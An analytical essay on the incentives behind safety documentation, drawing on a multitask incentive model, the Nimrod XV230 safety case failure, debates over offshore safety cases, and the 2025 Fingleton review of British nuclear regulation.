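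In the model, someone divides their attention between several tasks, and the personal cost depends only on the total, so more attention to one task makes attention to the others more costly. Holmstrom and Milgrom work through the case of a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. She pays him

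pay = α × measured timeliness + a fixed sum

If α is even slightly above zero, the builder earns more for hours spent on finishing early but nothing for hours spent on care. He therefore spends all his hours on speed, and the homeowner gets a worthless job on time. Her best contract sets α at zero. The builder then works only as much as he is willing to without a bonus, but he splits his hours as she asks because he doesn't mind how they are divided.

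The diesel depot can take the builder's place. It has a safety budget of £100,000 to spend in blocks of £10,000, each on either its safety file or its tank. The regulator scores the file out of 100, and the score is also the depot's percentage chance of approval. Each block spent on the file adds 8 points to the score. Each block spent on the tank adds 2 points, because the depot can mention the new valve in the file, and also lowers the yearly chance of a large spill, which starts at 10%, by 0.8 percentage points.

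If the depot's only goal is approval, it spends all ten blocks on documents. Its chance of approval is then 80%, and the chance of a spill stays at 10%. Moving one block to the tank would lower the chance of approval by 6 percentage points.

Now suppose the regulator also sends an engineer, unannounced, to trip the shut-off valve and measure the tank wall. Each block spent on the tank adds 8 points to the engineer's score, and documents add nothing to it. If the file and the engineer's test count equally towards approval, the choice looks like this:

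| One block of £10,000 spent on | Points towards approval, file only | Points towards approval, file and test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 8 | 4 |
| Tank | 2 | 5 |

The depot now spends everything on the tank, and the chance of a spill falls to 2%. The depot's chance of approval is only 50%, so it has a reason to oppose the test.

The test changes the depot's choice only if it counts for more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the decision. At 40%, a block of documents earns 4.8 points and a block on the tank earns 4.4, so the depot leaves the tank as it was. Real firms would probably shift their money more gradually, because the first pages of a file help more than the last ones. Even so, if a regulator adds a light inspection to a heavy documentation requirement, the inspection may have little effect.

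The depot will also spend its money on what the test covers. An engineer who trips the valve during the test doesn't find out whether drivers wedge it open at other times. The drivers' habits don't affect the score, so the depot has no more reason to spend money on improving them than it had to spend money on the tank before the test.

When nobody can devise a good test, the model implies that rewards for measurable work should be weaker. A regulator could set a standard for the file and give no credit for exceeding it. The depot would then save money on documents, but it would spend the savings on the tank only if it had its own reasons to prevent a spill, such as the price of the lost fuel. The builder's fixed wage likewise depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus.

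The depot's budget leaves out the possibility that writing the file makes the tank easier to improve. A more general version of the model allows for this. In it, the best reward for documents has the same sign as

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ is the value to the public of slightly more documentation, and *B*₂ is the value of slightly more risk reduction. *C*₂₂ measures how quickly risk reduction gets harder as the firm does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much harder risk reduction gets when the firm writes more. If the same overworked engineers do both jobs, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the regulator should reward documents only a little, or even discourage them. If writing the file shows the engineers where the tank is weak, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the regulator should reward documents more than it would for their own value alone. Much of the disagreement about safety cases is about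 the sign of *C*₁₂, which probably depends on whether the people who write the file also know the plant and can change it.

Documents aren't always the cheaper way to get approval, either. To avoid fitting a second shut-off valve for £30,000, the depot has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. If consultants would charge £40,000 for that analysis, the depot saves money by fitting the valve. It may still be overspending, but on equipment instead of documents.

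### Who objects to excess?

People with some power have pressed for cost control at Sizewell C. Ofgem (2025) told the government that it should ensure there was a robust value-for-money case before customers started paying, and that the case should allow for the large amount of risk moving from investors to customers and taxpayers. Consumer Scotland's *Response to UK Government consultation on the proposed amendments to Sizewell C* records that the government formally invited a consumer body to comment during the 2023 licence consultation and sent that body the financial model. The company has also given its executives and main contractors financial incentives to build the station for less than £38.2 billion.

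But people who watch the total are unlikely to object to a single safety study. A £10 million study is about one four-thousandth of the cost of the station. The government expects Sizewell C to add at most about £21 a year to a typical household's bill, so the study's share is roughly half a penny, too little for a consumer body to contest. Ofgem could exclude the study from the asset base, but if the nuclear safety regulator had asked for it, Ofgem's economists would have to argue that the regulator was wrong about safety. The company can also point to the project specification, which covers the cost of complying with legal requirements. American utility commissions probably face the same difficulty with any study that has "safety" in its title.

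### Who writes too much, and who writes too little

How much a firm writes should depend on how much of the cost it recovers. If it recovers a share *a* of its spending on documents, including any return on that spending, it will keep adding to them until one more pound spent raises the expected value of approval by only 1 − *a* pounds.

A company that recovers none of its spending on safety documents stops when the last pound brings in a pound's worth of approval. If it recovers half, roughly the position at Sizewell C above the threshold, it continues until the last pound brings in 50 pence worth. A contractor that recovers everything will continue until extra pages make no difference. A utility that earns 8% on capital costing 6% gets back about £1.33 for each pound it spends, so it would write as much as the commission would let it charge for.

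A firm that recovers the cost of its safety documents tends to produce too many, while one that pays for them itself tends to produce the least the regulator will accept. If the regulator responds by demanding longer files from both, the first firm will have more to charge for, and the second will have more requirements to meet perfunctorily.

### American reactors after price regulation

If recovering its costs makes a firm careless with money, the firm might also spend some of that money on extra safety, which would disappear once it had to bear its own costs. About half of America's commercial reactors went through that change around 2000, when utilities sold them to independent companies in the same reforms that deregulated the coal plants. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

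In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in the safety record at reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same years at reactors they kept. She found that safety improved after the sales. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, she describes fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. The sold reactors also generated more electricity, with earlier research that she cites putting the increase at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

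Hausman suggests that the new owners managed and maintained their reactors better because shutdowns cost them more. A reactor is cheap to run, so in a competitive market its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is idle, and safety incidents can lead to long shutdowns. A utility whose prices followed its costs had less to lose. She points out that this incentive depends on a strict safety regulator that can close unsafe plants. It also gives owners little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the law limits their liability. And it may fail at a plant that is about to close, where the owner has no future profits to protect.

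The evidence that the sales made reactors safer is at best weak, because it depends heavily on data from 2008 and 2009. Unsafe events are rare, so Hausman's estimates were noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the initiating events and corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods. These corrections made the estimated effect much smaller and less significant. The effect was statistically insignificant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*.

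The finding that output increased is better supported. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) also found an increase, using more years of data. The finding may not hold everywhere, though. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the analysis to reactors around the world and found that the effect of market reforms on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

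This experience gives little support to the fear that price regulation had been paying for extra safety. The new owners had to cover their own costs and ran their reactors more, but the events that Hausman counted don't seem to have become more common. The sales are weaker evidence about safety documents, because the reactors kept the same federal safety regulator and their owners still had to produce the paperwork it required, whoever paid for it.

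## Safety cases and the Nimrod failure

The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, gives more direct evidence about safety documents than the American reactors do. The aircraft caught fire despite having a safety case, and an inquiry then worked out who had written the safety case, who had checked it and how they had missed the danger.

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew got warnings of smoke and of a fire in the bomb bay, almost at once. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, described the next few minutes in a speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes a camera operator reported flames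 near the right-hand engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

### Fuel next to a hot pipe

The fire broke out in a dry bay, a compartment that sits beside a fuel tank but is supposed to stay free of fuel. A pipe, the cross-feed duct, ran through the bottom of the bay. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. Haddon-Cave said the hot pipes were at 400 degrees.

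His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the danger had built up in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another hot-air system to it in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. From then on, fuel that overflowed during refuelling could reach the hot metal. The review's executive summary appears in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

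An RAF board of inquiry worked without most of the wreckage, which disappeared after enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site. From photographs and recovered recorders, the board concluded that fuel had got into the dry bay and ignited on the duct. Haddon-Cave agreed, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely source. The coroner disagreed with him about the source. Their disagreement matters little for the safety case, because fuel from either source would have reached the same hot duct.

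### How the safety case missed the fire risk

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001 and lasted until March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, by then called BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser.

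BAE Systems did identify the danger of a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, listing it as hazard H73, but never properly assessed it and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the results, it gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished, and the review found that it had deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained.

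QinetiQ or the project team could have discovered this by reading the reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, then signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and didn't read the reports carefully. When the team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". The official who had led the team later told the inquest that the explosion had been rated "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action, Army Technology reported.

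There was also a warning in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, might have made the connection, but they had taken no part in writing the safety case and very few of them knew it existed.

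Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But most of that record was weak evidence about the aircraft being assessed. When work on the safety case began, the Nimrod had carried its permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years, and the RAF had recently begun to fly it much more intensively, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq.

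The Nimrod Review judged that a competent safety case would have led someone to fix the fault, preventing the loss of XV230. This is plausible because H73 was already on the list and only had to be followed up. But the same fault had survived for decades before anyone wrote a safety case. The safety case left the aircraft as dangerous as before and gave officials a reason to stop worrying about it.

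BAE Systems apologised the day after the review came out. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), it accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its "internal processes and procedures".

### The twelve faults

Haddon-Cave also looked at military safety cases in general and found twelve common faults, which he listed again in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

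About half of them involve excess. The documents were long and repetitive, often to justify an invoice or to give them a "thud factor" when they landed on a desk. They cost far more than the risks warranted. Their language was obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, preparing them mostly meant digging up design papers from decades earlier, which Haddon-Cave called archaeology.

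Safety-case writers started from the conclusion that an aircraft was safe and didn't look for what could make it unsafe. Some firms treated the work purely as compliance, following a fixed format, and a few had secretaries prepare the document. Auditors checked how a team had produced its safety case and paid little attention to whether the case was right. The writers described each aircraft as designed and ignored its age. They left out the people who flew and repaired it, and the finished document stayed on a shelf.

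The remaining fault, routine outsourcing, helps explain why the document could be both too long and empty. The ministry paid large sums to consultants who had little practical knowledge of the aircraft and in some cases might never have visited one. Working from an office, they could keep adding pages without ever seeing evidence such as a fuel stain. If the engineers at Kinloss had written the document, doing so might have led them to look inside the dry bay.

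The talk of invoices and thud factors is some of the clearest testimony about gold-plating in safety documents. It fits the expectation that people who charge for writing will write too much. But neither the ministry nor anyone in it gained by overpaying, and its logistics organisation was under orders to cut costs by 20% in five years. The ministry was more like the utilities that overpaid for coal than like a utility that builds to earn a return. Few people in the ministry read the documents closely enough to object to the waste.

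The Nimrod's safety case looks more like box-ticking. It took four years and cost about £400,000, or about £100,000 a year for an entire fleet, and the review described BAE Systems' work as rushed, with corners cut. According to Human Factors 101, a second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees alone, at least seven times as much as the first. Some of that money may have paid for analysis that the first one lacked, but the higher cost would also be expected if officials respond to an empty document by buying a bigger one.

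Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He wrote in 2001 that safety cases tended to become bureaucratic and that he did not want to encourage this. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Nimrod team began work the same year and repeated each of these mistakes.

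### Can a safety argument deliver bad news?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is asking people to argue for safety at all. She had advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases offshore. She argued against the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main psychological objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone asked to show that an aircraft is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. The reviewer starts from the same argument and is prone to the same bias.

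Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past accidents. In the same thread, an engineer who had used a safety case on a three-year rail project agreed with her about the bias but thought it affected every kind of regulation. That seems right, since an inspector can also want to believe that a required valve is working. But she can test the valve by tripping it, while a 300-page argument is harder to test directly.

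Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for bad reasoning in real documents. They found eight safety arguments that were open to the public and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two reviewers read each one separately and noted every fallacy, and then agreed on a final list:

| Safety argument | Length reviewed | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Agreed total |
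|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The first document contained a typical fallacy. It claimed to have direct evidence that the training planned for flight crews was valid, but only one of its four supporting statements concerned validity. The other three recorded only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The airspace document argued that the whole system would be safe because each region was, but it did not cover the handover of aircraft from one region's controllers to the next.

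The total of 29 overstates the problem, since 15 of those entries were the same faulty step repeated, and both airspace documents were preliminary. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion, so finding a fallacy doesn't show that the system is dangerous. Greenwell and colleagues said that they had judged only the arguments. The reviewers' lack of agreement is more worrying for regulators. Both reviewers spotted only four of the 29 fallacies in the first document. If two careful readers notice such different things, approval may depend a good deal on who reads the file.

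The study ended with a list of 33 fallacies to watch for. One is the verbose argument, in which irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weak claim. Unnecessary length can therefore hide flaws as well as waste money. The list leaves out deliberate deception, which Greenwell and colleagues assumed wouldn't occur in safety arguments, although the Nimrod handover meetings suggest it sometimes does.

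The safety researchers Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident but cannot reveal bad news. One way to check for it is to ask beforehand what result would change the decision. The diesel depot's monthly valve test has such a result, because the valve may fail to close. The Nimrod handover fails the check because the project team signed with 40% of the hazards still open, which was about as bad a result as it could have had.

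### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

In 2017, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Their defenders usually point to the North Sea oil and gas industry, where Britain has required them since the early 1990s. But Leveson's 2011 paper stated that some industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates, and gave offshore oil and gas as the example.

Peter Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, replied that she gave no source for this and that the published data didn't support it. He was then advising the US Chemical Safety Board on Deepwater Horizon. He had helped build the safety case regimes in Britain and Australia, so he was defending his own work. He is right that the claim needed a source. But his British figures start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't show whether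 accidents fell when it was introduced.

Earlier figures wouldn't settle the matter either. The most plentiful data are on injuries that keep someone off work, such as falls and crushed fingers, and Wilkinson points out that these don't track the risk of an explosion. Disasters are the right thing to count, but they are too rare. Suppose that before 1993 the North Sea could expect one fire like Piper Alpha every 20 years. Even if safety cases had changed nothing, there would be a better than one in three chance of no such fire in the next 20 years.

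Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and platforms, compared the cost of North Sea safety cases with the estimated insured losses the industry would have suffered if accidents had continued at their historical rate. The savings were more than twice the cost, according to Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*. The result depends heavily on which years are used to calculate the historical rate. If they include 1988, the absence of a second Piper Alpha may account for much of the saving, all of which the estimate counts as a benefit of safety cases.

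Britain also went from having very few offshore field inspectors at the time of Cullen's report, by the opposition's count, to having about as many offshore inspectors as rigs by 2014, on Leveson's figures. A platform operator who expects regular visits from an expert has good reason to be careful, whatever documents the law requires. Any improvement could therefore have come from the inspectors, the safety cases or both.

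Wilkinson thinks Leveson relied too much on the Nimrod, which he regards as a badly flawed version of the safety case method, and paid too little attention to the regulator's job of challenging what companies write. The Nimrod had no outside regulator to do this. Leveson also objects that few countries can afford such regulators. Norway had about 100 highly trained staff checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. The United States would need roughly 3,300 inspectors to match the Norwegian ratio. She expected American safety cases to go more or less unread.

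Leveson reported that some American firms were pushing for safety cases in the hope of escaping stricter procedures and saving money. Wilkinson replied that compliance was neither cheap nor easy. He cited a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, in which some companies doubted that safety cases were worth the cost, and one or two reportedly found that the expense could make it uneconomic to carry on. Both accounts could be true, since a safety case costs much more when somebody checks it.

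Vectra's review also contains the best evidence in favour of safety cases. It found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. The review collected perceived benefits, so it mostly shows what people in the industry believed. Still, it gives a specific and believable account of how a document might reduce risk. It also suggests that the benefit is largest the first time and may shrink with each revision.

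Comparisons between industries don't help much in judging whether safety cases work better than prescriptive rules. Leveson notes that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records under prescriptive rules. Wilkinson answers that the navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while oil platforms differ greatly from one another and belong to many companies. If regulators choose safety cases for varied industries, as Coglianese and Lazer's account suggests they should, those industries may well be more dangerous to begin with.

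Habli and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found very little on whether safety cases are worth having, although they are safety case researchers themselves. The main earlier study relied on published literature and interviews. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". A proper trial would be difficult because a company would have to assure the same system twice, with and without a safety case, and its managers are unlikely to pay for that. Habli and colleagues recommend watching engineers at work and testing rival explanations of how a safety case affects their behaviour, including the possibility that it does harm. They also point out that most other safety activities have no better evidence behind them.

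### Risk cases and counter-evidence

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write one for each type of aircraft, without contractors but with input from maintainers and crews. It should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York whose concerns he shared, suggested changing the claim so that the author would argue that the risks are under control and say where they aren't yet.

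By Haddon-Cave's account, the government accepted almost all of his recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records the defence secretary telling the House of Commons in December 2009 that the ministry would create a military aviation authority, which opened in April 2010. The name "risk case" didn't last, and the authority's later manual, MAA's *MASSC*, still calls the document a safety case. The manual also makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks. Giving the operator this responsibility is arguably better than the original proposal, under which the regulator would have owned the risk case and so had to judge its own work.

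It is hard to tell whether the reforms made aircraft safer. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* also covers another ageing fleet, the Sentry radar aircraft. The RAF effectively grounded the Sentries in 2016 after a routine inspection of the aircraft found serious wiring faults. At an engineering seminar the next year, speakers discussed poor maintenance of that wiring and insulation blankets of a type that had helped to spread a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance questioned how much had improved since 2006, but credited new managers with clear progress.

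Another repair targets confirmation bias by requiring safety case writers to list the evidence against each claim and answer it. Engineers call this evidence a defeater. For the depot's claim that its tank won't overflow, a defeater might be a photograph of a driver's wedge under the valve. The Nimrod safety case would have had to list the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s and the burst duct of 2004, and explain why an aircraft with that history couldn't catch fire.

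Greenwell and colleagues give this idea some indirect support. Their list of 33 fallacies includes ignoring available counter-evidence, and their two reviewers together found far more faults in the airspace documents than either did alone, so having several critics work separately probably helps. But their study shows only that critics find faults in documents, and nobody fixed an aircraft or a control room as a result. Searching for defeaters is also slow, and if a safety case's authors do it themselves, they will tend to think of objections they can answer. Each defeater also adds pages, which conflicts with Haddon-Cave's wish for short documents.

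A firm also has a reason to leave out its worst defeater. Suppose the depot's file gives it an 80% chance of approval, and admitting that drivers wedge the valve open would lower this to 70%. If it says nothing, the regulator may find out anyway, with probability *p*, and would then refuse approval. The depot does better by admitting the problem only if

70% > 80% × (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be more than one in eight. Someone outside the firm therefore has to find hidden problems at least that often, by visiting the site or at least by reading the reports. QinetiQ did neither thing well enough to learn that nearly half of the Nimrod's hazards were still open.

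## Why safety procedures accumulate

Sixteen years after Haddon-Cave reported on the Nimrod, a review of British nuclear regulation found many of the same faults in nuclear safety cases. The prime minister had asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. His report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), compares the growth of nuclear procedure to a one-way ratchet, because many people can add to it and nobody can reduce it alone.

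### How a nuclear safety case grows

Fingleton partly blames financial incentives. Much of the nuclear industry is close to a monopoly, and many of its contracts are cost-plus, so a firm gains little by resisting an expensive request from a regulator.

Firms may have good reason to give in to a regulator's requests even when they pay their own costs. Suppose a company has spent £5 billion on a half-built power station and pays 6% a year for the money. Each week of delay costs it nearly £6 million in financing alone. If an inspector suggests an extra filter that would cost £5 million, fitting it is cheaper than spending a week winning the argument. Fingleton found that firms generally expect the extra work to take less effort than a challenge. They also worry about their reputation with the regulator. He recommends contracts with stronger financial incentives, which would give firms a reason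 to fight the most expensive requests. But a firm that bears the full cost of delay may give in even faster on the smaller ones.

Some firms comply with demands that they only assume the regulator would make. One firm told the taskforce that it had decided against building in factory-made modules, partly because the regulator wouldn't have liked it. Using modules could have saved a lot of time and money, and the regulator told the taskforce that the firm had never asked about it.

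Standards also rise as firms copy one another. A firm can defend its precautions by pointing to "relevant good practice", the established ways of controlling a risk. The newest plant tends to set the standard for the next one, whether or not the risk has changed. When Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool. They cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative discussed was a ramp that would have required a 230-metre structure and a redesign of the whole site. The inspectors eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense.

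Several people may check the same work. Government guidance describes three "lines of defence" within an organisation: the people who manage a risk, a separate team that checks that they are managing it, and internal auditors who examine both. In the defence nuclear programme, the second and third lines now re-examine technical details that the first line has already reviewed, and the regulator has taken on part of the third line's role. Every reviewer can ask for another analysis, but it is less clear who would ask for one to be removed.

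A company dismantling an old reactor at Winfrith in Dorset had been removing asbestos under an approved plan for four years when a different regulator took over. The approval lapsed, and the company had to get its own asbestos licence even though its contractor already had one. The extra licence duplicated the records but did not change how the contractor removed the asbestos. The 12-month delay cost about £4 million, and postponing the next phase cost another £4.5 million.

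Experienced nuclear engineers are scarce, so firms treat the regulator's guidance as a checklist and pay consultants to write much of the safety case. Some regulators then pay outside specialists to assess it. A longer document creates more work for both groups and leaves the firm's own staff less familiar with the argument. According to Fingleton, some safety cases and environmental assessments have become so long that no single person can read and understand them.

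Firms that challenge safety requirements sometimes succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. This suggests that other firms overestimate the risk of a challenge, though those that challenge requirements may have the strongest arguments.

### How 0.02 millisieverts became a target

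The most precise example in the review concerns radiation. Doctors and engineers measure radiation dose in sieverts, or in millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. Regulators assume that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, by 5% per sievert, and that no dose is too small to carry some risk. HSE's guidance treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death from someone else's work as "broadly acceptable". Dividing one by the other gives the dose that carries this risk:

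0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) adopted this figure as its "basic safety objective" for the yearly dose to anyone living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, which is 135 times as much. The same assumption gives a risk for each of the other doses that Fingleton mentions:

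| Dose | mSv | Implied risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| A year in Cornwall, where natural radon is high | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |
| An average year in Britain | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Legal yearly limit for the public | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Recommended yearly maximum from one source | 0.3 | 1 in 67,000 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
| ONR's objective for a year near a nuclear site | 0.02 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

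The objective was supposed to save effort by letting inspectors stop examining a safety case once the risk fell below a level that justified their time. Defenders of the system told the taskforce that the objective was only a non-binding guide for inspectors. But ONR also described its objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and a firm that wants quick approval will naturally design to meet them. Even after meeting the objective, the firm still had a legal duty to make any further improvement that was reasonably practicable.

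The dose objectives in ONR's guidance were lowered in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Firms that did better than the old standard required therefore helped to create a stricter one.

In an extreme case, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency filters to two of its reactor's ventilation systems during the approval process. Fingleton says this expensive change reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the limit for the public, the filters reduce a neighbour's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of about one in 200 million.

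The comparison with natural radiation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people receive the natural dose whatever the nuclear industry does, while the objective concerns an extra risk that a company imposes on its neighbours. Whether 0.02 mSv is too strict depends on the cost of reaching it. Suppose 10,000 people live near a site and each receives 0.1 mSv a year. Reducing this to 0.02 mSv would prevent 0.04 deaths a year, or one every 25 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the reduction is worth £80,000 a year, or £4.8 million over the 60-year life of a power station. A £200,000 change to a chimney would therefore be well worth making, but a £50 million filter system would not. The true benefit may be smaller, because the effects of such low doses are very uncertain, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection cautions against adding them up across a population.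 Fingleton says that the dose targets add substantially to the cost of nuclear power, but he gives no figure in his chapter on risk.

### How strong is the evidence?

Fingleton was asked to speed up nuclear projects, and he took the government's commitment to building them as given. His report doesn't attribute comments made to the taskforce or cite the evidence behind its case studies, because he wanted people to speak openly and had to protect their privacy. Readers therefore can't tell whether a complaint that a filter was unnecessary came from an independent engineer or from the company that had to buy it.

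The case studies are also examples of excess, so they don't show how often inspectors ask for too much. Measuring that would require sampling inspectors' requests and counting how many led to a worthwhile improvement. Fingleton describes the industry's safety record as excellent, and the procedures he wants to cut may have contributed to it. Some American evidence supports this possibility, since reactors that went through longer licensing reviews had fewer safety events afterwards.

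British procedures can't be the only cause of high costs, either. Fingleton mentions huge overruns at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Vogtle in the United States, which all had different regulators. He attributes the overruns to technical complexity, divided responsibility, resistance to change and rigid processes.

The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents companies the review would help, called it an unprecedented opportunity in *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report*. Some environmental groups had told the taskforce that the existing rules on protecting nature worked well and that costs were high mainly because developers planned badly. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* is more favourable to the review but warns that regulatory change may not produce any new power stations unless the government also sorts out finance, skills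 and supply chains.

The account of how procedures grow is more convincing than any estimate of their cost. It relies on incentives that anyone can check, such as the cost of delay, and ONR officials have accepted much of it. An independent study of ONR's culture found that staff acted on values such as protecting its reputation and avoiding risk, which differed from its professed values of openness and accountability.

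### The attempt to reverse it

The government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations. Its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), called safety cases "excessively detailed" and said they should become short, practical statements that operators own and understand. It also described the 0.02 mSv figure as overly conservative. But the government kept the legal dose limits and the assumption that every dose carries some risk, and asked a panel of experts to define a broadly acceptable risk for the nuclear industry by June 2026.

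The UK government also tried to change attitudes. The chancellor wrote to firms and regulators, asking them to report within six months on how they were dealing with gold-plating. *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, quotes a government letter urging them to take cost and time as seriously as they would "in a competitive market". But a letter doesn't create competition, and the contracts that reimburse costs would also have to change.

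ONR issued new guidance on safety cases in June. Colin Tait, one of its deputy directors, said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that the guidance should help firms restore the safety case to its original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk. In July, ONR published a draft revision of its main guidance to inspectors, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). The draft tells inspectors to expect more analysis where the risk is higher and says that the safety case should avoid unnecessary complexity. It also replaces the "basic safety objectives" with "regulatory focus levels", which nobody should treat as targets. If a firm credibly estimates that the risk is below these levels, inspectors should not seek improvements.

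The draft would also raise several of the numbers. In a consultation paper on it, ONR (2026) proposed raising the level for people living near a site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the level for site staff who don't work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. It based the first change on the doses people might receive around existing and modern plants, on how accurately anyone can measure such small doses, and on the legal duty to restrict exposure. But the draft still puts the boundary of broadly acceptable risk at one in a million a year. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of five in a million. The new level may well be sensible, but it no longer follows from the standard on which ONR says it bases its framework.

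Firms will probably still design to the number despite its new name, because a level below which inspectors ask for nothing more is at least as attractive to them as the old objective. Any savings from the reform are more likely to come from the number being five times higher, which makes it cheaper to meet.

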